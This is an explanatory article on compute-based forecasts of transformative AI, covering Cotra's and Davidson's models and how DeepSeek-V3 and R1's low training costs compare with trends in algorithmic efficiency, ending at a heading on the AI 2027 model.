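# How AI Forecasters Revised Compute-Based Models After Surprises in Algorithmic Efficiency

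## What is a compute-centric forecast, and where do better algorithms enter it?

A compute-centric forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, based on how much computation it takes to build such a system and how fast the usable supply of computation grows. These forecasts have shaped much of the debate about AI timelines since 2020. They came under question in the winter of 2024–25, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models with low reported training costs. Those costs raised the possibility that forecasters had given too little weight to better algorithms.

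Forecasting AI progress from computing power is older than modern AI. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted that machines would match humans by 2010, based on the number of operations the brain performs each second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes its own model and earlier ones, rates this early record as surprisingly good. These early forecasters compared computers with a running brain, while their successors ask how much computation it would take to train a system with a brain's abilities.

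### Training compute and the date it implies

Developers train a model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by repeatedly passing data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually excluding the experiments that led up to the final run. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Because these numbers are so large, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

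The forecaster first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, meaning one that would affect the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecaster then projects how much compute a leading developer could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which the developer could afford the required amount.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives several reasons to base forecasts on compute even though data and ideas also matter. Compute is easier to measure than ideas, which have no unit. Many of the methods behind modern AI had been around for decades and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them. Compute had also grown much faster than algorithmic efficiency. By the summary's figures, compute had grown by a factor of ten billion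 since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 44 since 2012. Those figures made it natural to treat algorithms as less important, but the comparison is uneven because the 44 comes from a single image-recognition task.

### Effective compute

A developer with better methods needs fewer operations for the same result. The forecaster can account for this by lowering the compute requirement each year, or by keeping it fixed and scaling up the supply of compute instead. Both methods give the same date. The second uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If one FLOP with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten with 2020 methods, then a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ on the 2020 scale. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls because of better algorithms or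 better data.

When growth is steady, the wait follows from one line:

years to wait = log10(compute gap) / log10(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose the target needs a million times the effective compute of the largest training run to date, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the denominator is 1 and the wait is 6 years. If it grows 2.5-fold each year, the denominator is about 0.4 and the wait is about 15 years.

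The growth rate is the product of growth in spending, growth in the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress. If spending and cheaper chips together raise physical compute 2.5-fold a year, the wait without algorithmic progress is 15 years. Algorithmic progress of 4x a year raises the total to tenfold a year and shortens the wait to 6 years, with the same growth in physical compute.

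The formula also shows how much each kind of mistake shifts the forecast. At 2.5-fold annual growth, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by two and a half years, and a factor of a thousand moves it by seven or eight. A mistake about the growth rate scales the whole wait. In the example, assuming 2.5-fold growth when it is really tenfold makes the forecast nine years too late. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure about the requirement and still predict the date tolerably well, provided the growth rate is right.

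A compute-centric forecast rests on the strong assumption that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough with the methods of the reference year. Better algorithms then only reduce the amount needed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the decisive advance might be a new paradigm that no multiplier could represent. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post, explains his point by analogy with the aeroplane, which people became able to build between 1900 and 1920. The post concludes that no such paradigm shift had occurred and that "effective FLOPs" had turned out to be a workable measure of how the technology improved.

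### Cotra's Biological Anchors

Most later work starts from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on transformative AI (TAI) that Ajeya Cotra (2020) wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing one. The question has no single answer, so she gave six, called "anchors", each of which implies that training TAI with 2020's algorithms would take a different amount of computation.

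The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain performing about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or roughly 32 years. Cotra raised this estimate by about three orders of magnitude, partly because AI models learn from far more data than any child sees. The evolution anchor is the largest, and counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, and that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

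Between these extremes lie three neural-network anchors. They start from a model that runs on slightly more compute than a brain does, and they use scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size and the data it needs, to work out the cost of training it:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for F was 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with the number of parameters, with α about 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months or years for learning a new skill over a long stretch. H multiplies everything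 else, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much training compute. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and she split the family into short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10⁸.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
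| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

She acknowledged that the weights are her judgement, though she based one adjustment on an outside fact. She gave almost no chance to requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of everything up to 10²⁷, reasoning that companies could already afford runs of about that size and would have built a transformative system if that much compute were enough.

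The compute requirement is one of the model's four inputs. The other three determine when someone can afford it, and Epoch AI lists their values. The price of compute halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run grows rapidly until 2025, then doubles every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years.

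The forecast assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 2 years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every 3 years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. It capped the total reduction at two orders of magnitude for the anchors that required the least compute and five for the evolution anchor. The cap for the medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight, was three orders of magnitude, which halving every two years would reach in about two decades.

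After 2025, the yearly growth factors are about 1.3 for cheaper compute, 1.4 for spending, and 1.3 to 1.4 for algorithms. Their product is about 2.5, which is the slow case in the worked example.

The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. It gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 78% before 2100. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the 2020 result at roughly 15% by 2036 and said it had been close to her overall view at the time. In later forecasts, the model's output was not always this close to its author's own view.

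### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve at a rate fixed in advance. But a system well short of her target might already be able to help with AI research, which would raise that rate. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, models this feedback. It keeps her distribution for the compute requirement and replaces her fixed supply-side trends with an economic simulation.

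He measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would pay for itself and that an organisation could do it within a year. He defined takeoff as the time this share takes to rise from 20%, a starting point he called fairly arbitrary, to 100%. Reaching 100% requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does practically all cognitive work as well as a human professional.

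Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 100% of tasks would need four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20%, or 10³⁶ FLOP rather than 10³² at 2020 efficiency, though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The evidence is thin and conflicting. GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, for a total of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability, in humans and other animals, suggest about two.

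Dividing the distance by the yearly growth in effective compute, which is the earlier formula in logarithms, gives a rough length for the takeoff. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders take eight years. A fuller simulation of human investment, with more of the delays and bottlenecks, gives twelve years instead of eight. Letting AI do part of the work shortens the twelve years to five. He also ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs from ranges instead of using single guesses, and the median takeoff was about three years.

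If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, the people on it can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. Output can rise further because AI labour on the automated half soon becomes plentiful, but the tasks left to humans limit the gain. Davidson put the gain between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³ for an automated share x, which is 2 to 8 times at one half and 4 to 64 times at three quarters. The model also includes a limit from physical compute, which research on algorithms needs for experiments and which extra AI researchers don't provide.

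Astral Codex Ten's 2023 walk-through of the model reproduces a rough calculation for the period near the endpoint. If training a system used 10³² FLOP over four months, and running it takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenth of the same hardware could run about 100 million copies. Perhaps 20,000 good human researchers work on improving algorithms today. Even if doubling the efficiency of algorithms had become a hundred times harder by then, the copies would do so in about a month.

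The simulation therefore produces algorithmic progress itself, but it needs a starting value. Davidson used the earlier report's value, a doubling of efficiency every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, since most measurements in particular domains gave one to two years. He used that value and a shaky estimate of past research spending to calculate that each doubling of cumulative spending produces roughly 1.25 doublings of efficiency. With spending growing at 25% a year, efficiency would double every 2.2 years before any help from AI. He noted that a faster starting rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

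His median date for AGI was 2043, against the 2053 he gave for Biological Anchors. The decade came from a higher ceiling on spending, from AI's help with research, and from the possibility of making up for a weaker model by running it on enormous amounts of compute. (A single run with his preferred settings gives about 2040, and both dates circulate as "Davidson's forecast".)

### Catch-up and frontier progress

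Neither model could do without a figure for algorithmic progress, and the available data measured something other than what the forecasts called for.

Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained newer image classifiers only until these matched the performance of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times fewer operations than training AlexNet had, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. The study measured catch-up progress, which is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached.

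A forecast of transformative AI is about a capability that no model has had, so the relevant efficiency gains are the ones that let the leading developer reach new capabilities. This frontier progress is much harder to measure, because one would have to know how much compute the new capability would have taken with the old methods. Usually nobody has done that training run or could afford to.

Progress at the frontier can be slower or faster than progress in catching up to it. A developer who is catching up knows that the target is reachable, can tune directly for a known test, and can train on the stronger model's outputs (distillation). The leader has none of these advantages, which is a reason to expect slower progress at the frontier. Similarly, Cotra assumed a slower rate than the measured one because researchers cannot optimise directly for a system nobody has trained. But an old, easy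 target may also have little inefficiency left to remove, while a hard new one has plenty. Astral Codex Ten argues that this is why progress on AlexNet understated progress at the frontier.

The assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects the forecast date. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.7-fold a year. Substituting that rate for hers, while keeping her chip and spending trends, raises the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold a year and closes a gap of six orders of magnitude in 12 years instead of 15. The substitution is valid only if savings measured on an old target carry over to a new one. Similarly, a model that matches last year's best with less compute is direct evidence of catch-up progress, but it brings a transformative system closer only to the extent that its methods also help the leading developer.

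## What did DeepSeek's cheap training runs show, and were they off trend?

The hedge fund High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that scored close to leading American models on many tests. The company said the model cost under $6 million to train. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which builds on V3 and reasons step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on published benchmarks. CTV News reported that investors around the world sold technology shares because they worried that the new models threatened the dominance of AI leaders such as the chip maker Nvidia.

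Compute-based forecasts already assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so V3's low training cost should surprise a forecaster only if V3 needed much less compute than the trend predicted. Checking this requires comparing V3 with an earlier model of similar ability, and the answer depends heavily on the choice of model.

### What DeepSeek reported

Nearly all of V3's cost went on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek then adapted the model to longer texts and gave it a little post-training, the later stage in which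 a model learns to follow instructions or reason through problems.

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 in January 2025. It published the figure that September, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the breakdown.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
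|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, the experimental first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

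The dollar amounts are chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so they don't record what DeepSeek paid. R1's $294,000 covers only the added training and comes on top of about $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out.

Forecasters need the cost in FLOP rather than dollars, and a standard rule gives it:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens

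Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Multiplying six operations by 37 billion parameters and by the number of training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Epoch AI rounds this to 3 × 10²⁴), only about a third more than Google used for PaLM in 2022.

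Many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI tested this by calculating how close the chips came to their peak speed. An H800 can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the reported 2.66 million chip-hours could have delivered more than four times the FLOP that the training needed. The chips therefore ran at about 23% of peak, which is unimpressive. If DeepSeek had hidden a large part of the chip time, the true rate would be even lower. Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas to reach similar figures of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

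These checks show that the reported numbers are consistent with each other, but they assume DeepSeek reported the number of training tokens accurately. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count can't be verified from the published model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, conceded this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, while accepting the $6 million figure at face value.

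### What the headline cost left out

DeepSeek stated in its report that the $5.6 million for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of making an R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. The 5,000 chip-hours of post-training are too few to include making that model. R1's figure excludes DeepSeek's initial experiments on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model with older chips.

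Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate DeepSeek's other costs in *DeepSeek Debates*. They believe that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including the weaker versions for the Chinese market. They put its spending on chips above $500 million and the total capital cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion. They say that multi-head latent attention, one of V3's main innovations, alone took a team several months to develop. Neither $5.6 million nor $1.6 billion is the true cost of V3. The larger figure covers chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

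Other developers' computing budgets are a better guide to the missing part. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research and development compute. They estimated the cost of the final training runs from the FLOP used to train each released model, allowing for uncertainty about rental prices and how fully the chips were used. Final runs took 22.6% of the research compute budget at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, they took 9.6% of a budget of about $5 billion.

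DeepSeek has not published comparable accounts. If its final runs took a similar share of research compute, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply a total of between $26 million and $61 million. That is a rough guess, since the three shares cover about a year of each company's models rather than a single project.

The $5.6 million figure can still be used in a compute-centric forecast, because training compute by definition covers only the final run, for DeepSeek and for everyone else. Commentators went wrong by comparing DeepSeek's final run with other companies' entire budgets. Amodei objected that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Comparing final runs gives a gap of perhaps five or ten times, rather than the hundreds that the popular comparison suggested. The $5.6 million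 is the wrong number for a model like Davidson's, in which experiments produce the better algorithms, because it leaves out the research budget.

### How DeepSeek made the savings

V3's largest saving in FLOP came from using fewer operations per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest openly available model when V3 came out, on 15.6 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3's 14.8 trillion. But in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama.

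The reason is a design called mixture of experts. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters on every token. In most layers of V3, DeepSeek divided the main block of parameters into 256 small networks, called experts, and added one more that processes every token. For each token, the model scores the 256 experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 can therefore store a lot while using only about 5% of its parameters on each token.

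This works well only if the experts share the load. If a few of them receive most of the tokens, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts are chosen. After every training step, they lowered the bonus of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

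Mixture of experts also adds communication time, which the FLOP count leaves out. The experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel between them. Epoch AI estimated that sending tokens to their experts over the slower of the two networks in DeepSeek's cluster would alone take 11 days of a 55-day run. Adding the return trips and the correction stage could easily bring the total above 55 days. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the delay by sending each token to at most four machines and by scheduling transfers during calculations. Even so, the chips reached only 23% of their peak speed, and Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

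Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a language model needs while generating text. The model stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute it. V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it may also have improved the model's performance. DeepSeek's own tests on V2, V3's predecessor, showed gains over the usual memory-saving methods, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results.

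DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. With so few digits, one large value can make the small ones around it round to zero. The engineers therefore scaled numbers in small groups, added up intermediate results at higher precision, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error of a 16-bit version.

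Training with 8-bit numbers takes as many operations as before, but each one costs less, so a forecaster should count this saving as cheaper compute, not as algorithmic progress. It was also less novel than the other savings. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American developers had been training in 8 bits for some time.

R1's low cost has a different explanation. DeepSeek trained it mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them against a known solution or ran the code, so nobody had to grade them by hand. The method then scored each answer against the others in its group:

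advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with positive advantages. With this method alone, DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made the final R1 with additional examples and more rounds of training.

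The added training was cheap mainly because it used few chip-hours, about 5% as many as V3 itself. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated its cost at about $1 million, but had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step. It guessed 65,536, and the true number was 512. The actual cost was still a quarter to a third of the estimate, which suggests that the chips ran far less efficiently in this stage than Epoch AI had assumed.

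Amodei had explained the low cost in a similar way. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains if the developer already had a strong pretrained model. He expected this phase to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on such training. On this view, R1 shows that developers had found a new way to improve models, but it provides little evidence of how fast pretraining was becoming more efficient, so that evidence has to come from V3.

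Although V3 was catching up with existing models, its methods could in principle help the leading developers too. Epoch AI expected multi-head latent attention, the new balancing method and the shared expert to improve even training runs larger than any so far, whereas distillation mostly helps weaker developers catch up. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, likewise judged that V3's most important innovations work best at large scale.

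### The comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Amodei argued that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so matching it should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also considered V3 the weaker model, which he counted as about another factor of two in cost. On that trend, V3 should have cost roughly an eighth as much to train as Sonnet.

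The fourfold trend is the least precise of the three numbers the argument depends on. Amodei started from a 2020 estimate by his team that better algorithms improve efficiency by a factor of 1.68 a year. He thought progress had since sped up, and he added gains from better hardware and from using that hardware more efficiently. His figure is therefore a trend in cost, while Epoch AI's estimate of about 3x a year for pretraining covers only algorithmic progress.

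The time gap is also a little too long. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and Amodei described it as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, a fourfold yearly trend would give a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times, or 4.5 to 6.3 times with his allowance for quality.

Whether the factor-of-two allowance for V3 is justified depends on the task. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 42% of a set of real software problems, compared with 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it also scored lower on graduate-level science questions. On the mathematics competition, though, V3 scored 39% and Claude 16%. A reader who cares most about mathematics would drop the allowance or even reverse it.

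Amodei did not disclose Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, V3 cost about 5.4 times less, which is close to what the trend predicts under either version of the calculation. If it was $50 million, V3 cost about nine times less, which is somewhat better than the trend. His conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs, but the most important input is Sonnet's cost, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

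### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the training compute of Meta's model as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times V3's. Meta's model took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, according to Josephson, compared with V3's 2.788 million on H800s. V3 performed at least as well, scoring 75.9 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning where Meta had reported 73.3, and 59.1 against 51.1 on graduate-level science questions, though the two companies ran their tests separately.

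Meta released its model in July 2024, five months before V3. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year should reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3^(5/12), or about 1.6, over five months. A tenfold reduction at that rate should take about 25 months.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| What the comparison measures | Dollars | FLOP |
| Time before V3 | 7–12 months | 5 months |
| Assumed yearly trend | 4x | 3x |
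| Allowance for V3's lower quality | 2x | None |
| Expected saving | 4.5–8x | 1.6x |
| Actual saving | 4–9x, if Sonnet cost $20–50 million | At least 10x |

Algorithms had long been improving at about 3x a year, but measured against Llama 3.1 405B, V3 saved about six times more than that trend predicts. This contradicts Epoch AI, which also compared V3 with Llama but concluded that, given the trend, the improvement was not "highly unusual".

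The most likely explanation is that Meta's model was inefficient for its date. Meta chose a dense design with only minor changes to the standard architecture, rather than mixture of experts, to keep training stable. It also preferred simple post-training methods that were easier to scale. Mixture of experts had been around since at least 2017, the date of a paper on it that Meta cited. DeepSeek's V2, which combined mixture of experts with multi-head latent attention, came out in May 2024, two months before Meta's model.

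So known techniques could already have closed a large part of the tenfold gap when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Comparing two models doesn't average out developers' choices of technique the way a trend drawn through many models does. If Meta had reached the same quality with a sixth of the compute, V3 would have looked ordinary. Converting this one comparison into a yearly rate gives algorithmic progress of about 250x, which mostly reflects how far Meta had chosen to stay behind the best methods.

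The explanation has limits. V2's existence doesn't prove that anyone could have built a model as good as V3 in July 2024, and some of V3's methods were new. Smaller versions of Llama also did badly in the comparison. Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 but was clearly worse. Epoch AI attributed the gap to architectural improvements that Llama lacked and perhaps to poorer data.

Claude is a better reference than Llama for predicting when more advanced AI will arrive, because the leading developers' efficiency determines when new capabilities appear. Epoch AI compared V3 with the American companies' models and estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in efficiency. If that is right, the public learned from V3 how efficient training had become, but the leading companies learned little. The estimate is a best guess, though, because those companies keep their training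 compute secret. The evidence that V3 was on trend is therefore weaker than the evidence that it was far ahead of Llama.

Suppose the whole unexplained factor of six were a real, one-off gain for the leading developers. By the formula for waiting times, it would bring the forecast date forward by about two years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as in Cotra's 2020 forecast, or by about nine months with tenfold growth. A larger change would require evidence that algorithms were improving faster year after year, which a single release can't provide.

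### Later low-cost models

Some of the cheapest reasoning models since V3 cost little because another developer had already paid for most of the training. DeepSeek released several of these alongside R1. It took six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's pipeline. This process, called distillation, produced models that did better than the original versions.

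The examples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two or three passes takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of V3's training compute, and at V3's cost per operation it comes to a few thousand dollars. But the method requires a finished Qwen model and R1's outputs, and R1 in turn required V3. The few thousand dollars therefore cover only the transfer of an existing ability to another model. Counting them as the cost of creating that ability would make algorithmic progress look hundreds of times faster than it was.

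MiniMax and Z.ai offer a more useful comparison, because they pretrain their own models. The shares Denain and Wu found imply that MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs over roughly a year, and Z.ai about $27 million. Each sum covers several models, and they estimate that one video generator accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute. Other small Chinese companies could therefore afford training runs that cost about as much as V3's by 2025, but these totals don't show that compute requirements fell much below V3's.

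A developer that pretrains its own model can also train it on the outputs of leading models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. Patel and colleagues suspected that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models, though Amodei took no position on such reports.

Denain and Wu looked for signs of such borrowing in how companies divided their compute. A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so it should use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. With three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion.

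## Which published forecasts changed in 2025, and for what stated reasons?

Most of the prominent forecasts that changed during 2025 shifted to later dates. The forecasters who explained their changes did not cite DeepSeek's low training costs, even when they revised within weeks of R1's release.

Three developments reached forecasters at about the same time, and any of them could have shortened timelines. DeepSeek released its cheap models just after OpenAI introduced the reasoning models o1 and o3. Forecasters were also beginning to use Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes this estimate as a halving of required compute about every eight months, which works out to 2.8x a year. Epoch AI published the estimate in March 2024, nine months before DeepSeek-V3 was released, so forecasters who adopted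 it were responding to measurements of older models.

### Crox's re-run of Davidson's model

In early 2025, John Crox put newer data into Davidson's takeoff model. The online version's original date for full economic automation (100% on Davidson's scale of tasks) was 2040.

Crox first raised the assumed growth of effective compute from about 2.5x to about 12x a year. The original settings had physical compute growing about 1.9x a year and algorithms improving 1.3x, while Epoch AI's data showed the physical compute in training runs growing 4x to 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for only about half of the faster growth, and the other half came from companies expanding their training runs much faster than Davidson had assumed.

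The simulation calculates algorithmic progress from research inputs, so Crox could not set the rate to the observed 3x a year directly. He kept Davidson's estimate that each doubling of inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and calculated that inputs would have to grow 2.4x a year to produce the observed rate (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He found this plausible because spending on training compute was growing about 2.5x a year, and he expected research spending to rise roughly in proportion.

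His other change was to lower the compute requirement from Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox worked forward from existing systems. He estimated that companies could use late-2024 models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that these models had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured in terms of 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute. Going from 2.5% takes a little over five, so Crox put the requirement that far above 10²⁷ FLOP.

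| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows 12x a year | Late 2034 |
| Late-2024 models can automate 2.5% of AI research | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The two changes save about five and eight years separately but only about eleven together, because lowering the requirement by four orders of magnitude saves less time when effective compute is already growing quickly. Crox attributed about half of the total shift to the faster growth, which would make better algorithms responsible for roughly a quarter of the shift.

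The 2.5% is the least well-supported number in the calculation. Part of the evidence for it came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On these tasks, the best late-2024 models scored about as well as human researchers given four hours. These scores measure skill on short, well-defined tasks, so converting them into a share of all research work takes a lot of judgement. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. He called this change more debatable than the other and acknowledged that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the results substantially.

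He did not adopt late 2028 as his forecast. If training runs kept growing at the same pace past 2030, each leading developer would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He therefore built three scenarios in a spreadsheet. In the central one, growth in physical compute slows from 4x a year to about 2.5x by the early 2030s, and algorithmic progress slows from 3x to 2.25x. Full automation still arrives in 2027 or 2028, partly because the scenarios track the automation of AI research, which the model places a year or two before the automation of other work.

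The aggressive scenario has no slowdown, starts from 10% automation and reaches full automation in 2026. The conservative scenario starts from 1%, raises the requirement to 10³⁵ FLOP and reaches full automation in 2035. It also cuts algorithmic progress to 1.5x a year because of criticism that Epoch AI's figure partly reflects catch-up progress. The mean of the three dates is about 2030, which Crox used as his headline forecast.

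Crox did not use DeepSeek's costs in any of these estimates, and mentioned R1 only as one of several things that had led people to expect AGI soon. Reasoning models did affect the result, because he based the 2.5% partly on o1's abilities. He left their training methods out of the main calculation, but thought the aggressive scenario might fit best if those methods had raised algorithmic progress to 10x a year.

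### The AI 2027 timelines model

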